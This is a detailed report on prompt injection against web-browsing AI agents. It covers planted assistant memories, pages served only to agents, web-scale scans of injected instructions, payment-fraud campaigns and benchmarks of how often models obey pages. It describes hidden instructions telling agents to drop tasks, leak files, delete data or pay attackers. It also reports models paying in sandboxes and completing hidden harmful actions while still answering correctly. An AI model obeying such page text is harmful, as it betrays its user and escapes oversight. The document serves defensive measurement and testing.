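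Even if a company deserves the trust it asks for, the button fails two of the three questions. The user sees an offer to summarise a page, but the assistant also receives a command. That command arrives as part of the user's own message, so a defence that gives web pages less authority than the user may let it through.

An instruction on the council's page could influence an assistant while the page was in its context, but a stored preference could affect a purchase weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief's assistant recommends a cloud supplier because of such a preference. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a whole site may also trust comments and forum posts that strangers wrote there.

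Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A publisher's summary button should request only a summary. If the publisher also wants users to save it as a preferred source, it can ask them openly and separately.

The search companies' rules only partly cover this practice. Google's spam policies apply to Google Search, and Bing's section on AI manipulation applies to the models that Bing and Copilot use. A button that plants a preference in another company's assistant seems to fall outside both.

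### Pages that only agents receive

A website can often recognise an agent by the name it sends with its request, and serve it a different page from the one a person would get. In 2025 researchers at SPLX, a security company, demonstrated this with a site for a fictional designer. CyberScoop reports that human visitors saw an ordinary website, while AI crawlers received a version full of negative commentary about her. A user who asked an agent about the designer would have had no reason to suspect there were two versions.

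Chen and colleagues looked for such differences on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They requested each page as an ordinary browser and under the names of various AI agents, all within a minute or two. Pages can change by themselves, such as when an advertisement rotates, so they repeated the browser request to measure normal variation and counted only larger differences. A comparison without this step flagged 7.2% of sites even when both requests came from the same browser.

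A visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page fetcher received the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Most of the differences had nothing to do with AI. An unknown bot received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, compared with 3.2% to 4.6% for visitors using the names of AI bots.

Chen and colleagues read the suspicious passages by hand and found only four sites with text for AI systems that was missing from the browser version. Two served documentation for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher identified as Time in the report they cite, included text sponsored by a bank in the page it sent to AI agents but not to people.

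Google's search crawler did not receive the sponsored copy either, so people and the search engine saw the same content. Google's cloaking rule covers differences between the two, so the study's clearest example appears to fall outside it. The advertisement may have been accurate, and the page's code labelled it as sponsored, but a user who read only the agent's answer might never learn that a bank had paid for part of it.

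The low count may be too low, because Chen and colleagues could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses and could have missed pages that sites reserve for verified agents. They also compared only text. When pages did differ, the difference often affected the agent's answer. If a site gave the agent a shortened page, material changes in the answer were 61 to 78 percentage points more common than between two ordinary browser visits.

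An agent's operator can look for agent-only content by fetching important pages again as an ordinary browser. Text that appears only in the agent's copy should carry a warning, or at least a label, before it influences an answer.

### Owners who address agents to keep them out

Some site owners write to agents because they don't want to serve them. An owner may tell an agent to leave, ask it not to summarise the page, or request an unusual action that would show the visitor is a machine. These are commands to somebody else's agent, but their purpose is to protect the site.

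Site owners argue that they decide who may use their content and on what terms. An agent can take the useful part of a page without its user seeing the site, its advertisements or its subscription offer. Owners can't rely on robots.txt to prevent this, because AI companies differ on whether it applies to fetches requested by a user. On this view, a notice on the page is like a sign on a shop door, and an agent should respect it as a customer would.

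Users reply that the agent works for them. If they are free to open a page in a browser, they see no reason why software reading it for them should take orders from the page's owner. They also argue that obeying is a security risk, because an agent that follows a polite request to leave has accepted instructions from a stranger's page, and it can't reliably tell whether the owner, a hacker or someone in the comments wrote them.

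Site owners can refuse agents without relying on the model to follow instructions. Their servers can reject a request or ask for payment, as 3.9% of the refusals in Chen and colleagues' study did. Bing's "noarchive" tag keeps a page out of Copilot's answers, and its "nocache" tag limits Copilot to the address, title and snippet. These controls don't change the user's instructions to the agent, and an agent that is refused can tell the user that it could not read the page.

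Server controls can also block visitors whom the owner might have accepted. In 88% of cases where a site refused an AI page fetcher, its robots.txt did not exclude that fetcher. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to Chen and colleagues' imitation of it, so many sites were probably rejecting an unproven identity rather than the agent itself. This mostly affects smaller developers without a recognised network address. They also have a reason to lie about their agents' identity, because 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program was identified as Chrome. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let sites verify who runs any agent.

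Decoy pages are harder to justify than refusing access. Some sites serve suspected scrapers false or worthless text, and an honest user's agent may receive it by mistake. The agent then has no sign that anything is wrong and may pass the false text on as fact.

Site owners have their best case for a hidden instruction when they use it to detect agents. For example, an employer who wants to know which applicants let an agent write their answers might add a line to the application form that only software will notice. If the line were visible, applicants would remove whatever gave them away. But a screen reader can also read hidden text to a blind applicant, and the employer might then mistake that person for a machine. Such a line would not clearly break Google's hidden-text rule, since it isn't meant to manipulate a search engine, but Bing's 2024 rule made no exception for good motives.

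Chen and colleagues propose that an AI search tool should report the instructions it finds on a site. Their proposal concerns sites that publish directives to steer answers, but it could also offer a compromise on notices that refuse or limit agents. An agent could tell its user that a site's owner does not want AI tools to summarise it, and the user or operator could then decide whether to go on. A person would learn the owner's wishes without the page taking control of the agent. This would not satisfy an owner who wants the refusal to be binding, and it would not work for hidden lines used for detection, because reporting them would reveal them.

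## Finding injected instructions on the open web

Researchers who search the web for injected instructions find site owners' notices telling agents to keep out, along with jokes, advertisements and attempted fraud, often in nearly the same words. The largest search so far found such instructions on about 8 pages per million, and many were pranks or protests against scraping. Some pages try to make agents pay, but none of the research teams documented a user losing money because an agent obeyed a web page.

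### How a scan works

Researchers usually search a web archive, which saves them from sending billions of requests to other people's servers. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. Collecting and reading this data took fifty parallel processes about four weeks. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan IP addresses and so find servers that no page links to.

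A scan begins with a phrase search. Khodayari and colleagues collected wording from known attacks and earlier research, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to get 3,963 phrases. The Aho–Corasick algorithm combines all the phrases into one search structure and reads each page once, so the search time depends on the length of the page and hardly on the number of phrases.

A language model could recognise unfamiliar wording, but running one on a billion pages would be expensive. The model would also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand, it would flag 1.2 million of them, more than 100 for every page with a real injected instruction. It might also follow injected instructions in the pages it was checking.

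Researchers then remove pages that merely discuss injection. Tutorials, papers and security warnings quote the same phrases that attackers use, and Google reported in April 2026 that most matches from a simple search were harmless text like this. Researchers can usually tell the difference from the context. A phrase is probably an example if it appears in a code sample, but probably not if it appears in invisible text on a shop's page. A scanner that looked only for text addressed to agents would flag the March 2026 report on injections by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, because the report opens with a note asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

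People make the final decision on each match. Khodayari and colleagues saved a 1,000-character window of text for each match and recorded where the match appeared in the page. They grouped cases with the same structure, and two reviewers split the candidates and cross-checked samples. The reviewers confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches. Google added a step before human review, using its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's story or looked out of place.

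Khodayari and colleagues rejected more than half of the matches from Common Crawl, but only 34 of the 3,346 from Censys and Shodan. One likely reason is that they accepted every match in a response header as genuine, because the matched phrases have no ordinary use there.

The counts are minimums. A phrase search misses instructions that use unexpected wording, are written in most other languages, or appear in images. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login and can't be used to find sites that show instructions only to agents.

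### What the instructions ask for

The 15,387 instructions were on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another 144 templates appeared only once.

Some templates are common only because one site repeats them on every page, so page counts can make one publisher's practice look widespread. For example, the text that declares its page the authoritative source was on 540 pages, all on a single host.

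| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something unrelated |
| Promote a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 | Give only praise, or cite this page |
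| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 | Reveal standing instructions or access keys |

An instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues call disruption offensive and content protection defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts have instructions of both kinds, since the two host counts add up to 3,659. One of their examples is a request for random numbers, followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Site owners probably wrote many of the apparent attacks to spoil their text for scrapers.

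Requests that could do serious damage are much rarer. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 requests that included commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables, and 48 that promoted a job candidate to screening software.

About 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task, and 43% add language meant to free it from its restrictions. The first figure is high partly because many of the search phrases were themselves orders to disregard earlier instructions. The search would rarely find pages that try to persuade an agent more subtly.

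In the Common Crawl data, site operators published 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. A platform that checks only its own text would miss instructions from the last two groups.

### Where the instructions sit

More than half of the instructions were in response headers, which people never see and many agents never receive. The last column of the table follows from how the page representations work.

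| Placement | Instructions | Share | Representation that normally carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51.3% | Raw response |
| Page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 29.9% | Plain text, HTML, raw response, sometimes a snapshot |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% | HTML, raw response |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4% | HTML, raw response |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% | HTML, raw response |

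Models obey hidden instructions most often when they receive a page as plain text, but converting a page to plain text removes most of the instructions in this collection.

The X-AI header contained 6,535 of the instructions, and the X-LLM header contained 1,022, on 1,017 hosts. The X-LLM counts almost match those for a template instruction to give one fixed message forever, which appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, so about a thousand hosts probably share a single configuration.

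In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues checked what a person would notice by opening the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements. Of the 4,608 instructions, 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible, 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that did not load. At least 87% of the whole collection was invisible to visitors, counting the instructions in headers, comments and other places that browsers don't display.

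The share of deliberately hidden text may be somewhat lower. The most common sign of hiding, with 2,397 cases, was a contrast ratio below 4.5 between text and background. Accessibility guidelines set this as the minimum for ordinary text, but many people can still read pale grey text below it. Another 1,802 cases were outside the visible part of the window, which might include text that a visitor could reach by scrolling. An instruction in a header is also invisible whether or not its author meant to hide it.

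### How long they stay online

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a usable copy, 93% already had an injected instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures overstate how long a typical instruction lasts, because looking back from October 2025 misses instructions that had already been removed. Looking forward instead, to the January 2026 check, shows that 34% of the instructions in page elements had gone by then. Some were in job listings that had closed or forms that had changed.

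Injected instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites. An agent that reads mostly well-known news sites and encyclopedias should therefore encounter fewer injected instructions than one that compares small online shops.

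### Why other scans report different numbers

Security companies published narrower searches during 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, for Forcepoint, examined ten live pages found by phrase search. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examined two campaigns. Andrews, for Signals Corps, read only response headers. The researchers counted different things, so their results can't be added together.

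| Source | Published (2026) | What the team searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | March | Pages detected by its own systems | Shares by aim, with no total; 12 example cases |
| Sewani | April | Live sites matching four phrases | 10 cases |
| Google | April | Several Common Crawl archives of 2–3 billion pages | Categories, with no totals; malicious cases up 32% |
| Zscaler | July | Malicious sites | 2 campaigns |
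| Andrews | October | Headers of 217 million responses | 7,959 sites addressing AI; 30 attempting injection |
| Khodayari and colleagues | November | 1.2 billion addresses, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts |

The sources also overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page with instructions for an agent to send $5,000, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site selling running shoes.

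Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Of these, 7,271 only pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Just 30 attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Counting every site that addresses agents as an injection attempt would make the total 265 times as large. A detector that relied on header names alone would also have wrongly flagged another 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI agents.

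Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in the headers of about 1,640 hosts, while Andrews found them on 30 sites. Khodayari and colleagues accepted any header that contained one of their phrases, whereas Andrews classified headers by the kind of request they contained. The choice of data probably explains more of the difference. At most 179 of the roughly 1,640 hosts can have come from Common Crawl, the archive Andrews used, and the rest came from Censys and Shodan. Andrews also read fewer than a fifth as many responses.

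Reports can classify the same text differently. Khodayari and colleagues and Unit 42 both found a page with instructions for a model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues list it under system disruption, which they class as an offensive aim. Unit 42 gives it the lowest of four severity levels, which covers playful and protective text. Google's categories include harmless pranks, helpful guidance, search promotion and deterring agents, as well as malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files.

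Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by what would happen if it worked, so an order to delete a database is critical even if no agent that reads the page has access to one. Such orders made up 14.2% of its detections. Google also found pages with instructions for an agent to delete all the files on a user's machine, but it considered the example it examined unlikely to succeed and thought most of the people who wrote such pages were running experiments or playing pranks.

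Unit 42 found 37.8% of its instructions in visible text, compared with under 2% in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Part of the gap comes from headers, which Andrews points out are not among Unit 42's delivery methods. Unit 42's percentages are also approximate. Its text gives 9.5% for attempts to get past content moderation, while its chart gives 5.5%.

The 32% rise Google reported between November 2025 and February 2026 is hard to interpret without the number of cases. If each case were independent, a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance. The starting count would have to be about 90 for a 32% rise to stand out from random variation. One template copied to a group of sites could also produce the whole increase. The figure is consistent with growing interest in injection, but doesn't establish how fast that interest is growing.

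Researchers also disagree about what repeated wording means. Sewani thinks shared templates on several sites suggest organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say their data do not show coordination. People copying a joke or a protest from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's and Sewani's reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

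### How often models obeyed real instructions

Finding an instruction on a page does not show that a model will follow it. In the summarisation runs by Khodayari and colleagues, compliance ranged from 0.2% on raw responses to 3.9% on plain text. The 0.2% figure understates the risk, because about a quarter of the raw-response runs failed when the input was too long, and a model with a larger context window might have followed the instruction.

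The 0.2% also comes from only two or three runs out of 1,300 in which the model followed the injected instructions. Excluding failed runs leaves about 965, and with so few successful injections the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. That is close to the 1.1% for HTML, so the experiment gives little evidence that raw responses protect a model better.

Models explicitly pointed out the injected instruction in 16% of all runs. The rate was 25.1% for closed-source models and 4.8% for small models. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

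Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different instructions at random, so one that appeared on a single page counted as much as one that appeared on thousands. The rates are averages over wordings, and could differ for the pages an agent visits. Any header instructions among the 100 would have been missing from the plain text, HTML and snapshots, which would lower the rates for those three forms.

### The chance of meeting one

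The Common Crawl results allow a rough estimate for an agent that opens pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages:

    9,676 / 1,200,000,000 = about 8 per million, or 1 page in 124,000

That is close to the rate in llms.txt files, where Common Crawl found four genuine injections among 584,107 files, or about 7 per million. Multiplying the page rate by a compliance rate gives the chance that one random page read ends in obedience:

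| What the agent receives | Compliance | Random page reads per success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | About 3 million |
| HTML or accessibility snapshot | 1.1% | About 11 million |
| Raw response | 0.2% | About 62 million |

An agent that read 100 random pages a day as HTML would encounter an injected instruction every three or four years and follow one about once every 300 years. At the same rates, an operator whose agents read a billion pages a day in total would see about 90 successful injections a day. Many of these would do no more harm than producing a strange summary.

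This estimate is too high in some ways, because it includes pages whose only instruction is in a header, which an agent reading HTML never receives, and ignores the lower rates on popular sites. But the phrase search also missed some instructions, which lowers the estimate.

A bigger problem is that agents open pages that a search engine ranks highly for a particular question, and an attacker can aim for that ranking. Both campaigns that Zscaler described did this by filling their pages with terms that a user or agent might search for, such as the name of a software library or a financial service. A developer's agent that searches for the exact name of a fake library may find the attacker's page at the top every time, even if such pages are rare on the web as a whole.

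Suppose an attacker's page came up in one of every 10,000 searches by coding agents, and the agents opened it and paid as often as the models in Zscaler's test, in which 4 of 26 did. One search in 65,000 would then end in a payment, about 170 times the estimated rate of one in 11 million. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but the example shows that an attacker needs little search visibility to make the random estimate irrelevant.

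### Campaigns aimed at money and moderation

The first of the two campaigns Zscaler reported posed as documentation for a Python library. The page claimed that a developer had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. It repeated the claim in structured data and in a block of text positioned off-screen, with steps for paying by card or cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, a script produced a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the fraud did not depend on agents.

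Zscaler linked the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each leading to a similar site. Other sites in the group asked for small payments, for example to buy market analyses or settle copyright disputes, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspects the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If he is right, limiting the size of each payment would not stop this kind of fraud, but requiring the user's approval might.

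Zscaler gave an agent access to a browser and a payment tool in a sandbox, with no real money and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to rank the fake site first and repeated made-up signs of trust, such as a high user score. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they were also given the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the test included other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent would be more likely to spot an imitation if it looked up the company's official web address before judging a page.

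Unit 42 found similar attempts to obtain money. One page contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, another to donate, and a third to subscribe to a paid plan. Sewani also found a donation request in page metadata, under a name that made it look like a technical standard. Of Sewani's ten cases, four were in comments, four in text hidden by styling, one in metadata and one in plain view.

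Other injected instructions target software that checks content. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained instructions for AI systems that review ads. The page contained 24 separate attempts to get the ad approved, using invisible text, encoded text and several languages. Its author had labelled the methods in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad reviewer. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that the company found on its own hosting platform in March 2026. The scripts contained instructions meant to mislead Cloudflare's detection systems.

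### Attempts and confirmed losses

To confirm a loss, investigators would have to show that an agent read a particular page, followed the instruction on it and sent money or data as a result. They could establish the first two points from records of the agent's page visits and tool calls. For a payment, they should find a matching amount in the recipient's account.

The cryptocurrency wallet in the fake library campaign comes closest to evidence of a successful injection, because it received payments. But they were larger than the 0.0012 ether that the page requested, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The payments therefore don't show that any agent was deceived.

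OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, later stated that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's own report does not show this. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, made clear that the four models had paid in Zscaler's own sandbox.

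Two other reports could be mistaken for confirmed losses from instructions on web pages. An alert from Rescana lists a LinkedIn post whose title claims that Morse code tricked AI agents into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency. The title does not establish that the message was on a web page or that anyone verified the loss. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported a warning from CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency. Those payments were real, but they involved attackers using AI to abuse companies' payment procedures, which is a different threat from a web page containing instructions for someone's agent.

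Losses may still have happened without anyone noticing. A user may not question a $3 charge, particularly if the agent described it as a licence fee for a task it then completed. An agent that recommends the wrong product leaves no suspicious transaction. Operators are best placed to find such cases because they can compare the pages their agents read with what the agents did next.

The coding agents that installed unclaimed packages named in companies' llms.txt files left better evidence than any of these campaigns. But those agents were following ordinary documentation, which a scan for injected instructions would not have flagged.

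### Searching a single site

A site owner can apply the same method to one site and read every match, which nobody can do for a billion pages.

1. For each type of page, save the full server response, including its headers, and a copy of the page after its scripts have run. An instruction may appear in only one of them.
2. Search both copies for text that addresses AI systems or tells them to disregard earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues have published the instructions they found, without the sites' addresses, and these can serve as a phrase list.
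3. Read the headers, comments, structured data and metadata separately, since nobody will notice a problem there by looking at the page. Include image descriptions and text that the styling hides.
4. On a platform, search job advertisements, product listings, reviews and comments as well as the site's own text.
5. Find out who added each match and why. A security article that quotes an attack can stay, and so can a notice that the owner chose to publish. Remove anything that nobody can explain, and check how it got there.
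6. Repeat the search after installing a plugin or changing the site's template, either of which can add the same text to every page.

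## Testing whether an agent obeys a page

Scans of the web show which injected instructions an agent may encounter, but an operator also needs to know how its own agent would respond to them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent does what the injected instruction asks. The result depends heavily on the test. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.49% for GPT-5.5 when injected instructions were used as found, and 65.23% on the same 1,024 tasks when an automated attacker could revise the instructions after each failure.

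### Setting up the test

An operator can test an agent as follows.

1. Write down the user's request and the correct result, and keep both the same in every run. For the council page, the request could be to find the yearly cost of the bin service, and the correct result would be £52.
2. Make two copies of each page that differ only in the injected instruction.
3. Give the agent both copies in the same page representation, and check that the instruction is in what the model receives. If a text extractor drops it, any model will look safe.
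4. Decide before the first run what counts as success for the attacker. Choose something that the tester can check directly, such as a new file or a sent message, because an agent may report an action that it never took.
5. Use test accounts, invented data and a payment tool with no money behind it. Reset them all before each run.
6. Run each pair several times. Record the model version, settings and safeguards, and decide in advance how to count refusals and crashes.

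Agents also fail on ordinary pages, so a tester needs the clean copy to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested two web agents on tasks in 12 product categories, and repeated 60 of its cases without the injected instruction. One of its two failure rates was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, depending on the agent and model.

A short test can't establish that an agent is safe. If the agent never obeys the page in 100 independent runs, the true rate at which it obeys could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs in which the agent never obeys. Ten runs on each of 30 pages are weaker evidence than one run on each of 300, because the agent will tend to treat the same page the same way each time.

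### Four results for each run

A single success rate hides differences that matter to a user. Suppose the council page tells the agent to email a private file to an outside address:

| What the agent does | Notices the instruction | Begins to follow it | Completes it | Finishes the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports £52 and warns the user | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drafts the email, deletes it and reports £52 | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
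| Sends the file and reports £52 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns the user and refuses to use the page | Yes | No | No | No |

The third case is the most dangerous, because the user gets the right answer and has no reason to check what else the agent did. It is also common among successful attacks. In one BrowseSafe++ experiment, 194 attacks changed files, messages or other data, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task.

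A model can follow an injected instruction even when it is able to recognise the attack. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models tasks on attacked pages, and separately asked each model whether the same pages contained an injection. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed the injected instruction, the same model recognised the attack when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the instruction on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

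These rates are high partly because "followed" included any step towards obeying the instruction, such as adopting a format that only the injection requested. The agents also had standing instructions not to pause for confirmation. In Chen and colleagues' sandbox tests, which counted an attack only if it achieved its whole goal, Sonnet 5's rate for unrevised instructions was 2.05%.

Refusals can change a score just as much. When asked to detect injections in HTML, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean pages it assessed. Counting each refusal as a warning raises that figure to 23.6%.

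### From AgentDojo and WASP to BrowseSafe++

Earlier benchmarks established the practice of scoring the user's task separately from the attacker's goal. AgentDojo (2024) gives agents realistic tasks that involve untrusted data from tools, so researchers can compare attacks and defences under the same rules. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP (2025) puts injected instructions into realistic web tasks and separates partial progress from completion. Chen and colleagues say that neither benchmark uses instructions collected from live pages or pairs each attacked page with a clean copy.

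A fixed test also becomes less useful as models improve. In July, The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its latest model scored above 97% on several injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. By September, OpenAI had dropped two of its older tests because recent models passed almost every case, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's safety tests. Developers now rely more on automated attackers and on attacks collected in public competitions.

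BrowseSafe++, published in October 2026, has 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean copy, a user task and an expected answer. For 32,187 of them, Chen and colleagues, who include staff of the AI search company Perplexity, took the injected instructions from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept these instructions unchanged but rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy. The other 6,488 attacked pages reuse instructions from an earlier version of the benchmark.

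Every page in the benchmark comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues checked that the instruction appeared in all four, and moved it elsewhere on the page if it didn't. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare how well models recognise the same instruction in different representations, but not to measure how often converting a page removes an instruction. Such removal protected Saxton's agents from two of the six instructions on his council page.

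The collection probably leaves out the instructions that models find hardest to recognise. It includes a page only if a classifier or a list of cues flagged it and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged it to contain an injection in at least four of six votes. This probably makes detection scores too high, especially for GPT-5.5, which helped choose the pages and was then tested on them.

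### Results by representation and language

The table shows how well some of the models detected injections. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 14–15% |
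| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 19–21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 18–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 21–28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 4–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 67–71% |

The models' ranking changes with the representation. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on the other two. A model can miss an attack in one representation and catch it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best representation, but 87.7% if a warning in any of the three counted as catching the attack.

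Screenshots lowered detection scores more for some models than for others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from 83.2 on its best text representation to 78.7 on screenshots, while GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 78.4 to 37.5. The experiment doesn't compare how often agents obeyed the page in each representation.

Half the pages in the test contain an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found a much lower rate on the open web. At that rate, a model that wrongly flags 14% of clean pages would raise about 17,000 false alarms for every page that contains an attack.

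Chen and colleagues report the number of pages and instructions in each language, but not how models scored in each. About 89% of the injected instructions are at least partly in English, compared with 78% of the pages. In 24.4% of pairs, the instruction shares no language with its page, and most of these are English instructions on pages in another language. A test that translated each page and its instruction together would miss this pattern.

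The benchmark is too small to support firm conclusions about most other languages. Its test set has 314 instructions in Spanish, but only 18 in Korean, 17 in Japanese and 4 in Hindi. An agent that resisted all 17 Japanese instructions could still have a true failure rate of 16%. An operator with many Japanese users would need to collect more pages.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, every agent receives the same instructions, regardless of how it responded to earlier ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responded and tries again. Chen and colleagues ran both on seven models, with up to 64 attempts per task in the adaptive test. The last two columns show the adaptive results separately for attacks that only had to change the agent's answer and those that had to change files, messages or other data.

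| Model | Instruction as found | Within 64 attempts | Answer only | Change to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
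| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Results on the fixed test were a poor guide to results on the adaptive one. Sonnet 5 obeyed the original instructions four times as often as GPT-5.5, but less than half as often when the attacker could revise them. Every model was also easier to mislead into a wrong answer than into an unauthorised action. A test that checks only for unauthorised emails or payments would miss the most common kind of successful attack, which for the council page might be an answer that gives the wrong bin charge.

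Neither test measures how often an agent will obey a page in ordinary use. Most publishers can't see what a visitor's agent did with their page, so they can't revise an instruction the way Chen and colleagues' attacker did. But an attacker can buy access to the same agent and practise on it first. The fixed test is closer to what an agent faces from text already on the web, while the adaptive test is closer to an attack by someone determined to target that agent.

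A fixed collection also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues counted 614 combinations of attack type, placement and goal among the instructions from live pages, and 133 of these first appeared in 2026. They dated every instruction, so a tester can limit a test to those that appeared after a model's training ended.

### Published success rates

Developers publish their own results in system cards. VentureBeat reports the Claude Opus 4.6 figures below, and The Decoder reports those for later Claude models. The GPT-6 Astra card gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both on OpenAI's own test and on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers two smaller models, and a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their scores. SecurityWeek reports Google's results on an email task, but these are for two older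 Gemini models, so the table also includes BrowseSafe++'s result for a newer one.

| Model | Date | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 5.5% |
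| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% |
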